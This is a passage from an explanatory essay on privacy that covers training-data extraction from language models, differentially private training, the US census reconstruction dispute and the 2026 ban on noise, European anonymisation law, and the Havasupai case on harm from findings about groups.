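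They could not extract any of the 713 with a realistic number of attempts. For the easiest one, the probability was about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an adversary would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing it. The adversary would also have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The texts whose membership was easiest to detect were not the easiest to extract.

This suggests that a model can carry a detectable trace of a text without being able to reproduce it. Language models do sometimes reproduce their training data, however. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues, who extracted memorised passages of copyrighted books from models that anyone can download. A famous book is likely to appear in training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, while the model in the smaller experiment was trained on each text only once.

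Testing whether someone's data was in the training set and testing whether the model repeats that data cover different privacy harms. If a hospital trains a model only on the messages of patients with HIV, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Membership reveals almost nothing when a company trains a model on everyone's email, so the main risk there is that the model will repeat what a particular person wrote.

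### A guarantee for each sequence of text

Attack experiments can reveal leaks, but only a guarantee can rule out attacks that nobody has tried. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it trained with differential privacy throughout, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models (*VaultGemma*, 2025). Developers more often apply differential privacy only to *fine-tuning*, the later stage that adapts a trained model to a particular use. The VaultGemma team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the much larger body of text from the first stage remains unprotected.

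A model normally learns by adjusting its parameters a little after each batch of text. In differentially private training, the developer limits how much any one example can change the parameters, then adds noise to the combined adjustment. For VaultGemma, an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The guarantee has an ε of 2 (a factor of about 7.4) and a very small δ. This guarantee is weaker than the ε of 0.1 in the smoking examples, but much stronger than no limit.

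The protection seems to make the model less knowledgeable. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares models by FactScore, the percentage of claims in a model's answers that a reference source supports. On questions about AI, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, while Gemma 3, a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy, averaged 51.9%. On science questions, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 averaged 50.4%. GPT-2, a much older model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 27.7% on AI and 39.1% on science.

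Feldman's work on memorisation would predict a loss of this kind, since a private model can't learn much from a fact that appears in only one sequence. But part of the gap may come from other improvements, because Gemma 3 belongs to a later generation than the Gemma 2 series whose data VaultGemma shares. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on the same text with and without the noise.

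### Facts that many people repeat

The guarantee applies to individual sequences, but a person's secret can appear in many of them. If Alice writes about her illness in 20 blog posts, removing one of them leaves the other 19. At ε = 2, the limit for all 20 together is e^40, which is too high to protect her in practice. A developer could solve this part of the problem by treating everything one author wrote as a single record, but this would require more noise.

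Brown and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that a difficulty remains even then, because people write about one another. Suppose Alice never mentions her illness online but tells ten friends in confidence, who each mention it in a private message. If a company trains a model on these messages, the fact comes from ten different authors. Protecting each author's messages does not protect Alice, and she has no record of her own to withdraw. The model may learn about her illness the way it would learn the capital of France, by seeing it in several places.

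Alice's position resembles that of the woman whose nine housemates revealed her infection, but here it is even more clearly a mistake to call the result population knowledge. Her illness turns up in many messages because ten people know about it, whereas the link between smoking and lung disease turns up in many records because it is true of many people. Differential privacy cannot distinguish the two, because neither depends on any single contributor.

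A developer could define a record as everything that anyone has written about Alice. That would give her the right protection, but somebody would first have to find it all. Her friends may use a nickname, or mention only that she has missed work again and is seeing a specialist. Her employer may recognize her from a message that a stranger could not connect to her. Even if a developer could trace every reference, the records would overlap, because many messages concern several people.

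Brown and colleagues conclude that protecting data is not the same as preserving privacy, and that users cannot consent to arbitrary uses of their words. They think the only way to truly preserve privacy is to train language models exclusively on text that people intended to be public. This would keep the ten friends' messages out of the model, but the model could still learn from public text how to guess a stranger's traits from their writing.

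The rule also depends on whose intention counts. A widow who names her husband's hereditary disease in a newspaper obituary intends everyone to read it, but their children may not have told anyone they are at risk.

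## The US census dispute over inference and disclosure

In the dispute over the 2020 US census, people with different views of privacy argued about the same published figures, and both sides ran experiments. For the 2010 census, the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics. Many described a single census block, the smallest area the Bureau reports on, and some blocks have only one resident. The Bureau protected these figures mainly by *swapping* some households' records with those of households elsewhere. It also released a sample of individual records under much stricter rules. The sample covered a tenth of the population and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

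The Census Bureau had assumed that tables were safer to publish than records. A team of its employees and contractors tested this assumption by trying to turn the 2010 tables back into records, and the Bureau used the results to justify adopting differential privacy.

### Turning tables back into records

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that the block has a single resident, who is white. Another shows a white man there aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that the resident is not Hispanic, so combining the three tables gives his record.

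Reconstructing the records for larger blocks requires software. Each published count becomes an equation for the number of records with certain features, and the program looks for a set of records that satisfies all the equations. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records satisfies them all. Twelve of the residents are Black and four are white, and the only man aged 67 to 69 is white.

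The team used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct everyone's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They also calculated how far two reconstructions of the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one reconstruction was possible. An adversary can do the same calculation with public data to find out which blocks they have reconstructed exactly.

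For the 97 million, only one reconstruction fits the tables when ages are grouped as in the block tables, such as 25 to 29. This answers part of the objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities. The objection is stronger for exact ages. About 92% of the reconstructed records matched an original census record by age group, but only 47% by exact age.

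### Adding names, and comparing with guesswork

Reconstructed records have no names, so the team imagined an adversary with a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The adversary looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age as a person on the list, then assumes that the record's race and ethnicity are that person's. The team tried this with commercial lists from around 2010 and with a nearly perfect list taken from the census, and checked the results against people's confidential answers.

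An earlier version of the experiment produced a headline figure of 179 million people re-identified, or 58% of the population. Critics asked how many of these matches someone could have made without the attack.

*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) reports that Ruggles and Van Riper built random records from national statistics, and that these did roughly as well as the Bureau's reconstruction. A simplified calculation shows why this is possible. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 160 combinations of age and sex. Someone who invents a record such as "woman, 43" for a block of 100 people has a 47% chance of describing a real resident. Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper let one real person count as a match for several invented records. If each person could match only once, the success rate in this example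 would fall below 40%, but chance would still account for many matches.

Francis tested the attack against real 2010 census data, using only the kind of inference that census statistics are meant to support. He called the result a "simple inference non-attack". For example, if most people in a block are white, someone who guesses that a particular resident is white will usually be right, without reconstructing any records.

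Abowd and colleagues later ran this comparison themselves, and their results support the critics for the population as a whole:

| How the adversary chooses a person's race and ethnicity | Correct with the commercial list | Correct with the nearly perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| From the reconstructed record | 68.5 million (41.2%) | 208.5 million (77.9%) |
| The most common combination in the block | 76.3 million (45.9%) | 205.1 million (76.6%) |
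| At random, in proportion to the block's make-up | 66.3 million (39.9%) | 177.7 million (66.3%) |

The percentages are shares of the people for whom the adversary made a guess. With the commercial list, an adversary would have been more accurate ignoring the reconstruction and guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block. The headline figure had the same weakness as an attribute inference test without a comparison group of people outside the dataset, because it didn't separate what the records revealed from what anyone could have guessed without them.

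### People who differ from their neighbours

Guessing the most common answer fails for anyone who differs from most of their neighbours. Without the white man in his late sixties, the Alabama block would have 12 Black residents and three white ones. An adversary who knew only those totals would give him a 20% chance of being white, but the published tables show with certainty that the race on the matching record is white. Nearly all of that 80-point gain comes from including his record. The adversary still couldn't be certain of the man's own race, because the Bureau might have swapped his household's record with another, but 96% of records in the swapped file still agreed with the originals.

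Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction. The commercial list placed 908,000 such people in the right block. The team also protected the 2010 data with other methods and repeated the attack.

| Data or method of guessing | People guessed | Correct | Accuracy |
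|---|---|---|---|
| The tables published in 2010 | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95.4% |
| Tables after swapping 5% of homes | 723,000 | 710,000 | 98.2% |
| Tables after swapping 50% of homes | 485,000 | 371,000 | 76.4% |
| Tables from the 2020 system, with differential privacy | 193,000 | 42,000 | 21.7% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's make-up | 649,000 | 136,000 | 20.9% |
| Guessing the block's most common combination | 649,000 | 21,000 | 3.3% |

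This is much better evidence of a leak than the national totals. The last row is a weak comparison because the team had selected people for whom that guess was almost certain to fail, but the reconstruction also did far better than proportional guessing. Under the 2020 system, the reconstruction's advantage almost disappeared. Swapping half of all homes protected people less well than the 2020 system did and made most of the statistics far less accurate.

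The 95% figure still overstates what an adversary with a commercial list could have done. It leaves out everyone the list placed in the wrong block, and only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on block, sex and age group. The team also used confidential answers to identify the people who really differed from their neighbours. An adversary would have had to rely on the reconstructed records, some of which described households the Bureau had swapped in from elsewhere.

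The number of people exposed is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people, but that is the size of the whole group when the adversary has the nearly perfect list. The adversary guessed for about 2.4 million of them and got 2.3 million right. With the commercial list, the adversary guessed correctly for 560,000 people, or about one American in 550.

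Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity as examples, and point out that people might worry more about revealing a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more occupants than their lease allows. They argue that a larger attack could expose such facts, but they didn't carry one out.

An adversary also doesn't need every reconstructed record to be right, as long as they know which ones to trust. In 2023 Dick, Dwork and colleagues published a reconstruction method that ranks records by confidence. Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures* explains that adversaries can work backwards from published totals to sets of records that fit them. If several sets fit, a record that appears in nearly all of them is more likely to be correct than one that appears in only a few. Muralidhar's objection is therefore only limited reassurance, even for blocks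 with more than one possible reconstruction.

### Predicting race from a surname and an address

In 2021 Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested the new system differently, using a standard method to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. One set of predictions used the 2010 census data, and two used versions of that data to which the Bureau had applied differential privacy. For the three main racial and ethnic groups, the predictions from the protected data seemed as accurate as those from the original data. The researchers concluded that the new system might not provide "universal privacy protection".

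The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses Bayes' rule to estimate a person's race from their surname and the block they live on. For each race, it multiplies that race's share of the block by the share of people of that race who have the surname. It then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter lives on a block with 30 Black and 70 white residents and has a surname shared by 0.2% of Black Americans and 0.05% of white Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the block by its surname percentage gives 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.060 for Black and 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 for white. The chance that the voter is Black is 0.060 out of 0.095, or 63%, up from 30% based on the block alone.

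If noise changes the published counts to 27 and 73, the prediction falls only to 60%. If the voter is Black and the Bureau leaves out her record, the prediction falls to 62%. The prediction depends almost entirely on other people's records, so a system designed to hide hers has little effect on it.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, signed by ten specialists, argues that the result is evidence that the new system worked, because the protected data remained useful for a standard statistical method without exposing individual answers. It adds that such a prediction is not about the individual, because it changes if she moves across the country or takes another name.

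That argument shows that the prediction didn't come from her census form. If guessing from general patterns can violate privacy, she may still have a complaint, but the Bureau couldn't resolve it by adding a little more noise.

The distinction between learning about a group and learning about a person is also less clear in small blocks. Suppose the same voter is one of three residents and the only Black one. With exact counts, the method gives her a 67% chance of being Black. Without her record, it gives zero, because the other two residents are white. The same method now depends heavily on her own answer. Noise makes a bigger difference here, because the published count of Black residents might be zero or one whether or not it includes her.

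Kenny and colleagues argued in 2022 that data about small areas lets an adversary learn more about a person's race than the adversary knew before. Jarmin and colleagues treated this as a failed attempt to measure the with-and-without difference. In their 2024 reply, *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues said they had been making a before-and-after comparison all along.

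They also rejected the sharp distinction between predicting race from surnames and reconstructing records, arguing that reconstruction is also statistical inference. Reconstruction uses the published totals as constraints, while the surname method applies Bayes' rule to outside information. An adversary could predict individual records better with both methods than with either alone. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on how closely the results match the confidential records and on how disclosure is defined.

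They are right that the choice of method doesn't settle whether there has been a leak. Removing one person's record barely changes the surname prediction in a block of 100 but can change it completely in a block of three. Reconstruction likewise reveals little more about someone who resembles their neighbours, but a great deal more about the man in Alabama. To find out what a person's own record reveals, the Bureau has to measure how much removing it changes what an adversary can infer, whichever method the adversary uses.

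Kenny and colleagues also pointed out that the Bureau's attack, as first used to justify the new system, hadn't measured disclosure as Jarmin and colleagues now defined it. The later account by Abowd and colleagues partly corrects this. Ideally they would have removed each person in turn and repeated the whole attack, but that would have taken too much computing, so they used guesswork instead.

### Facts and definitions

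Experiments have narrowed several of these disagreements. They showed that, for many blocks, the 2010 tables allow only one reconstruction. They also showed that reconstruction is no better than simple guessing for the population as a whole, but much better for some people who differ from their neighbours. It is still uncertain how well an outsider could do in practice, partly because that depends on the quality of the names and addresses available. Abowd and colleagues say that better lists existed by 2020.

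Both sides of the argument over the North Carolina voters accept that the protected data predicted race about as well as the older data. They disagree about whether a prediction based mainly on other people's answers can show that a privacy system has failed. Each side's view depends on what it thinks the system is for, so more data would not settle the argument.

By 2024 this disagreement was narrower than the first exchange had suggested. Kenny and colleagues wrote that they, too, believed any system should allow statistical inference, and that the main question was how to balance accuracy against privacy. They had found that an early version of the new system undercounted people in racially mixed areas. By their account, the Bureau acknowledged the problem and dealt with it before the final release. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about how much accuracy to give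 up for privacy, because that is a question of values.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The dispute also reached the courts and the White House. Alabama sued to stop the new system, but the case was eventually dropped and states drew their voting districts with the protected data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned adding noise to the Bureau's new statistics.

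The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes *coarsening* the preferred form of protection, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or combining areas. The Census Bureau may use *suppression*, or withholding figures, only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), last revised on 17 August, explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. It applies to new releases, so the published 2020 census results will not change.

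*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that officials defended the order at a statistics conference in August. They argued that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain, and said the department wants to maintain public trust. The 2020 system may have been easier to distrust because the Bureau was more open about it. Jarmin and colleagues say that the Bureau had kept its 2010 swapping method secret, and that many people didn't know it had altered the data. In 2020 it published the program's source code.

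The officials also said that the Bureau's reading of the confidentiality law had not changed. The law still forbids publishing information that would let someone re-identify people, including by reconstructing the database. The Bureau must therefore still guard against the attack that led it to adopt differential privacy, but without using differential privacy or its predecessor, swapping, in new releases.

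Coarsening can make an attack much harder, but rounding exact counts by a fixed rule can't satisfy differential privacy at any value of ε. If the Bureau rounds to the nearest ten, with fives rounded up, 144 becomes 140 and 145 becomes 150. An adversary who knows the other 144 cases can tell from the published figure whether Alice is the 145th. The officials said the Bureau could still use random rounding and random samples of records under the order, so some uncertainty remains possible.

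Suppressing one number in a table doesn't protect it if the table gives the total and all the other numbers, because a reader can find the missing one by subtraction. The publisher therefore has to hide other figures too. Abowd and colleagues applied the suppression rules from the 1980 census to the 2010 data and found that, even without this second round of hiding, the rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables used for drawing voting districts. Mapmakers need figures for individual blocks because districts must have roughly equal populations, and when the Bureau publishes the data, nobody knows where the new boundaries will be.

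The Bureau may find a coarser design that keeps more of this information, but the officials gave reasons to expect less detail. The 1980 redistricting file, the last without noise, had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block-level data for only some areas. Abowd told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find such coarse data unusable. He is not a neutral judge, because he led the adoption of the system that the order rejects, but the suppression test supports his assessment.

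Accounts of the August session differ on how much data the public will lose. Hart (2026) reported in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau was not discontinuing any data products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, citing attendees' notes, said that the Bureau would stop publishing entire datasets. Two days after the session, the Bureau indefinitely delayed new data from the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households. It expects to finish moving that survey to permitted methods by 2029.

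A later administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census. The Bureau plans to publish trial data for that census in mid-2027, and Jarosz and colleagues report that the trial will include a simulated version of the confidential records. Because outside researchers will know the true values in the simulated records, they can check how accurate a proposed method is and how well it protects people. The experiment on the 2010 data relied on people's confidential answers, which the Bureau cannot publish.

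## Who should answer for harm caused by research findings?

Suppose the smoking researchers do everything right: their participants consent, they publish a count with noise added, and the result is true. Alice's insurer still reads the study and charges her more. If anyone should answer for that, it could be the publisher that released the figure, the researchers and the committee that approved their study, or the insurer that used the result. American and European rules mostly do not hold the publisher, the researchers or the committee responsible.

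### What American ethics boards may weigh

In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board has to approve most government-funded research on people before it begins. Under the regulation 45 CFR 46.111, the board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. But the board should not count as risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

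A board can count the discovery that smoking causes lung disease as a reason to approve a study, but it can't count the higher premiums smokers will pay as a reason to refuse, even if those smokers are participants. The best defence of this one-sided rule is that boards have no special skill at predicting what insurers or governments will do. If they tried, they could find a reason to block almost any study of a socially sensitive subject.

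SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, has tried to work out how far the exclusion reaches. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommends that boards consider harm to people outside a study, but only if it follows directly from how researchers conduct the study or report its results and the risk is greater than those of everyday life. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The results could directly stigmatise the family of any teenager with a criminal record, so a board should look at how the researchers design the study and present their findings. The possibility that the authorities might later use the results to put such families under surveillance would be too speculative for the board to consider.

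Boards would mostly disregard insurance harms under this distinction. If researchers study a cluster of teenage suicides, SACHRP wants boards to consider the risk that reports will identify the families, but not the risk that insurers will refuse those families life insurance, because a refusal depends on a chain of later events. Alice's premium also depends on an insurer's later decision, so a board would disregard it too.

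The committee doesn't apply the line consistently. Its table of harms that boards should learn to recognise includes a genetic study of early-onset dementia, after which participants' relatives might be refused life or long-term care insurance. Here, as in the smoking study, an insurer has to learn of the result and decide to act on it, so it is hard to see why only one of the two harms should count. SACHRP also accepts that a harm can be very likely and still remote in its sense. An insurer's response to the smoking study is highly predictable. The line may be a sensible way to divide work between ethics boards and other bodies, but someone may still be responsible for harms that fall outside it.

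The US government has compensated people outside a study before. From 1975 it paid 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left infected men untreated. That harm came from withholding treatment, though, and would have occurred even if the researchers had published nothing.

### Statistics about groups

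American law on federal statistics also leaves the insurer free to act. An agency that collects data for purely statistical purposes may not use them in identifiable form for any purpose that "affects the rights, privileges, or benefits of a particular identifiable respondent". Jarmin and colleagues give the examples of a health authority tracing someone's sexual partners and the police tracing payments for illegal goods. Both might have good reason to do so, but a statistical agency is not allowed to do either.

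The law protects respondents' identifiable data. A published rate identifies nobody, so the law doesn't stop an insurer from applying it to Alice, whether or not she answered the survey. The law also defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups, so it is the agency's job to produce facts that other people can apply to group members.

That division of responsibility is harder to accept given what happened in 1942, when the Census Bureau gave the US Army detailed counts of where Japanese Americans lived. The counts helped the army remove them from the West Coast and intern them, and the army didn't need anyone's census form to do it. Most of the counts would also raise little concern in a with-and-without comparison, since leaving out any one person would barely have changed them.

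The government was responsible for the main wrong, the internment. But the Bureau is harder to excuse than the smoking researchers. The researchers published a finding that anyone could read and that smokers themselves could benefit from, while the Bureau supplied figures to a particular user that was about to harm the people the figures described. A publisher who knows that much about how someone will use a release has some responsibility for the result, even if the release reveals no one's record.

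### How Europe narrowed its test of inference

European data protection law, now mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't apply to anonymous data. The EU's data protection authorities set out three tests of anonymity in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The tests cover singling out, linkage and inference, the same three risks that the Anonymeter software measures. The opinion defined inference as "the possibility to deduce, with significant probability, the value of an attribute" from other attributes.

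Taken literally, this could turn much medical knowledge into personal data. If 90% of the older smokers in a dataset have some condition, a reader can deduce with significant probability that another older smoker has it. The Working Party probably didn't intend that. It accepted that the statement "this route has 160% more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays" would be anonymous, provided the operator had deleted the underlying travel records. But it didn't explain which inferences from group figures should count.

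It did warn that people can lose privacy when somebody uses even properly anonymised data to make decisions about them. That would cover the insurer's use of the smoking study, although the warning refers to laws on private life rather than data protection law.

The authorities' successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), returned to the question for AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion notes that developers often design models to make inferences about people whose data they did not use for training, but its test of anonymity leaves those people out. A model counts as anonymous if there is only an insignificant chance that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set or obtain such data by querying the model. A hospital's model could pass this test and still accurately predict illness in new patients.

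The GDPR does not cover a truly anonymous model, but it does cover the personal data that a user later collects and puts into it, such as the details a hospital enters for a new patient. The EDPB takes this position even if the developer trained the model unlawfully before making it anonymous.

In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the related question of who has to treat a record as personal data. The case, EDPS v SRB, began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared with Deloitte.

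According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), coded data are not always personal data for every holder, because a recipient may be unable to work out whose they are. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, since that duty depended on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments. The ruling makes responsibility depend on what each holder can do with a record. It does not help someone like Alice, who supplied no record and whom the insurer can already identify.

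The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which update the 2014 opinion, give her the most direct answer. The public could comment on them until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, an inference counts against anonymity only if it is "specific" and "meaningful". An inference is specific if it is about a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the released data, and is something nobody could have learned from general knowledge or data about the general population.

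The EDPB gives the example of a bank that studies anonymised records of old loans and finds that people with a certain combination of characteristics tend not to repay. The bank then concludes that a new applicant with those characteristics, who was never in the dataset, is a high risk. This inference is not "meaningful" as the draft uses the term, so it doesn't stop the loan records from being anonymous.

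To find out whether an inference relies on someone's data, a publisher should ideally trace how a reader would draw it. If the process is too opaque to trace, the publisher can remove the person's records, produce the release again, and see whether the inference still works. European regulators have adopted this with-and-without comparison, in draft, as a test of whether a release contains personal data.

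The draft's version is looser than differential privacy because it sets no equivalent of ε. Under a footnote, the only question is whether the release would lead to a "significantly different" belief, one on which somebody might act. The test also works poorly for small groups. In another of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that everyone on a team answered a survey about company culture and nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5. The board says this result relates to each member individually. But if the company removed one person's answer from a team of ten, the manager would see nine low scores and probably guess that the tenth was low too.

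A footnote to the draft would attribute an inference to the population at large if it can still be made after the removal. Another footnote defines the population at large as a large group whose characteristics someone has estimated from a sample. Nine colleagues don't fit that definition. The draft doesn't specify which footnote takes precedence, and the same problem would arise with Alice's nine infected housemates.

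The loan applicant has some protection. The EDPB says that the bank's conclusion about her is certainly personal data, even though the records behind it are not, so the bank has to follow the GDPR when it produces and uses her score. In 2023, the EU's highest court also held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score automatically can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve what the computer recommends.

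European law may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data, partly to deal with coded records, but a leaked draft from the member states dropped it the following February (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for coding records (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but they still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. Neither outcome would do much about harm from general findings, because the debate has mainly been about when a coded record still belongs to an identifiable person.

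### The Havasupai case

All these rules were written with individuals in mind, but the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in and around the Grand Canyon, objected to research findings about them as a people.

In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from about 200 members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood it was for research into their high rate of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples into the Americas. The tribe found out in 2003, after a member attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. It sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood.

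One complaint was about consent, because the donors said they had agreed to diabetes research. The geneticist who led the project defended the work. The form the donors signed was broader and referred to the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". That wording might cover schizophrenia, but it is hard to see how it covers migration.

The other complaint was about the findings. Reports of inbreeding and schizophrenia could stigmatise everyone in the tribe, and the migration research contradicted the Havasupai's belief that their people originated in the canyon. Members who gave no blood had as much reason to object to the findings as the donors did, even if every donor had signed a form listing all three subjects. Donors could still have complained about consent if the researchers had found nothing unwelcome or had never published.

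Differential privacy would have addressed neither complaint. It doesn't restrict what researchers use a sample for, and its protection weakens for groups, so the researchers could still have reported what the 200 donors had in common.

The researchers and their university should answer for any breach of consent. The settlement paid the donors and returned their blood, but it left the second complaint open, because no court decided whether a true finding about a group can wrong its members. The rules on consent are also weaker than the case might suggest. As SACHRP points out, research on data that can't identify individuals generally doesn't count as research on human subjects. A team that obtained old samples without names might therefore not need a review board's approval, even if it planned to name the tribe in its results.

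### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose that people should have rights over what companies infer about them, not only over the data they provide. Before using a high-risk inference, such as one that invades privacy or damages a reputation, a company would have to explain why the data were an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference was relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the method was accurate and reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

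The proposed right against unreasonable inferences would help a customer whose lender wrongly predicts that he is ill. It might also help the woman to whom Target gave a pregnancy score, since a retailer would struggle to explain why it needed to know before her family did. It would do little for people like Alice, because the inference about her is accurate and the insurer can show that smoking is relevant to its costs. Her only argument would be that smoking is an unacceptable basis for a premium. The right would let her make that argument, but it doesn't specify how a judge should decide it.

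### Bans on particular uses

Lawmakers can decide in advance who is responsible by banning certain uses of information. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information, including family medical history, against people. If one of them breaks this rule, a person whose relative took part in the dementia study can hold it responsible without showing that anyone breached their privacy.

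The Act doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and insurers have a serious argument for keeping it that way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of an insurer's 1,000 customers carry a gene that raises their average cost to $10,000 a year, while the other 900 cost $1,000 each. If the insurer can't ask about the gene, it has to charge everyone $1,900. Customers can still take a test themselves, and if 300 people without the gene decide that $1,900 is too much and leave, the premium for the rest rises to about $2,290, which may persuade more to leave. Lawmakers can prevent this by making insurance compulsory or subsidising it, but then other customers or taxpayers pay the extra cost.

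A ban therefore requires a decision about which risks people should share. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 stopped American health insurers in the individual and small-group markets from charging people more because they were ill, but let them charge tobacco users up to 50% more. Under that law, an insurer may raise Alice's premium because she smokes, but not because she has lung disease. Someone who thinks this is unfair disagrees with a choice Congress made, which has little to do with the smoking study or the method used to protect its participants.

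### Group consent

The Havasupai had leaders who could have refused consent on the tribe's behalf. Under a rule of group consent, researchers would have to ask these leaders as well as each donor, and ask again before studying a new subject. This would address the tribe's second complaint better than the other remedies, because people who never donated blood would have a say through their representatives.

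It would also let those representatives overrule other members. A Havasupai woman whose son has schizophrenia might badly want researchers to study it, and it isn't obvious that a council should be able to refuse on her behalf. Most groups that findings describe have no council. Nobody can speak for all smokers, or for everyone whose shopping resembles a pregnant woman's. Even if a tribe refuses, geneticists could learn something about its ancestry from the DNA of related peoples who agreed to take part.

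Consultation is a milder alternative. SACHRP warns that researchers who release results without consulting the community, such as the prevalence of alcohol use in an identifiable group, can add to the harm and cause distrust. Some HIV research networks have community advisory boards that comment on studies while researchers are still designing them. Consultation lets members of a community raise objections without giving any one body a veto over the rest, but researchers may ignore those objections.

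### Review before publication

The last proposal is to have someone review sensitive findings before publication. American ethics boards are badly placed to do this, given what the regulation excludes from their review, and they may never see a study that uses only anonymous data. SACHRP assigns responsibility for harm from such studies to sponsors, institutions, researchers and journal editors, among others, so each can reasonably expect another to act.

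A reviewer with the power to stop publication could also do harm. One of SACHRP's examples is a study of whether credit scores predict how well people do in their studies and careers. If they do, hospitals choosing trainee doctors might use the scores to turn away poorer applicants. But if a reviewer suppressed the result, a hospital could still run the same analysis privately, and applicants would have no evidence to challenge it. People trying to find out why poorer trainees were struggling would lose that evidence too. The reviewer would have to guess whether publishing or suppressing the result would do more harm, and nobody could check the guess if the finding stayed hidden.

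Reviewers have a stronger case when they judge only how researchers present a result. They can ask whether a paper needs to name the community it studied, or whether it describes a small difference between groups as though it applied to every member. Such questions would have prevented some of the harm in the suicide example, because researchers can often report what they learned without naming the town. They would not change Alice's premium, because nobody can report that smoking causes lung disease without mentioning smokers.
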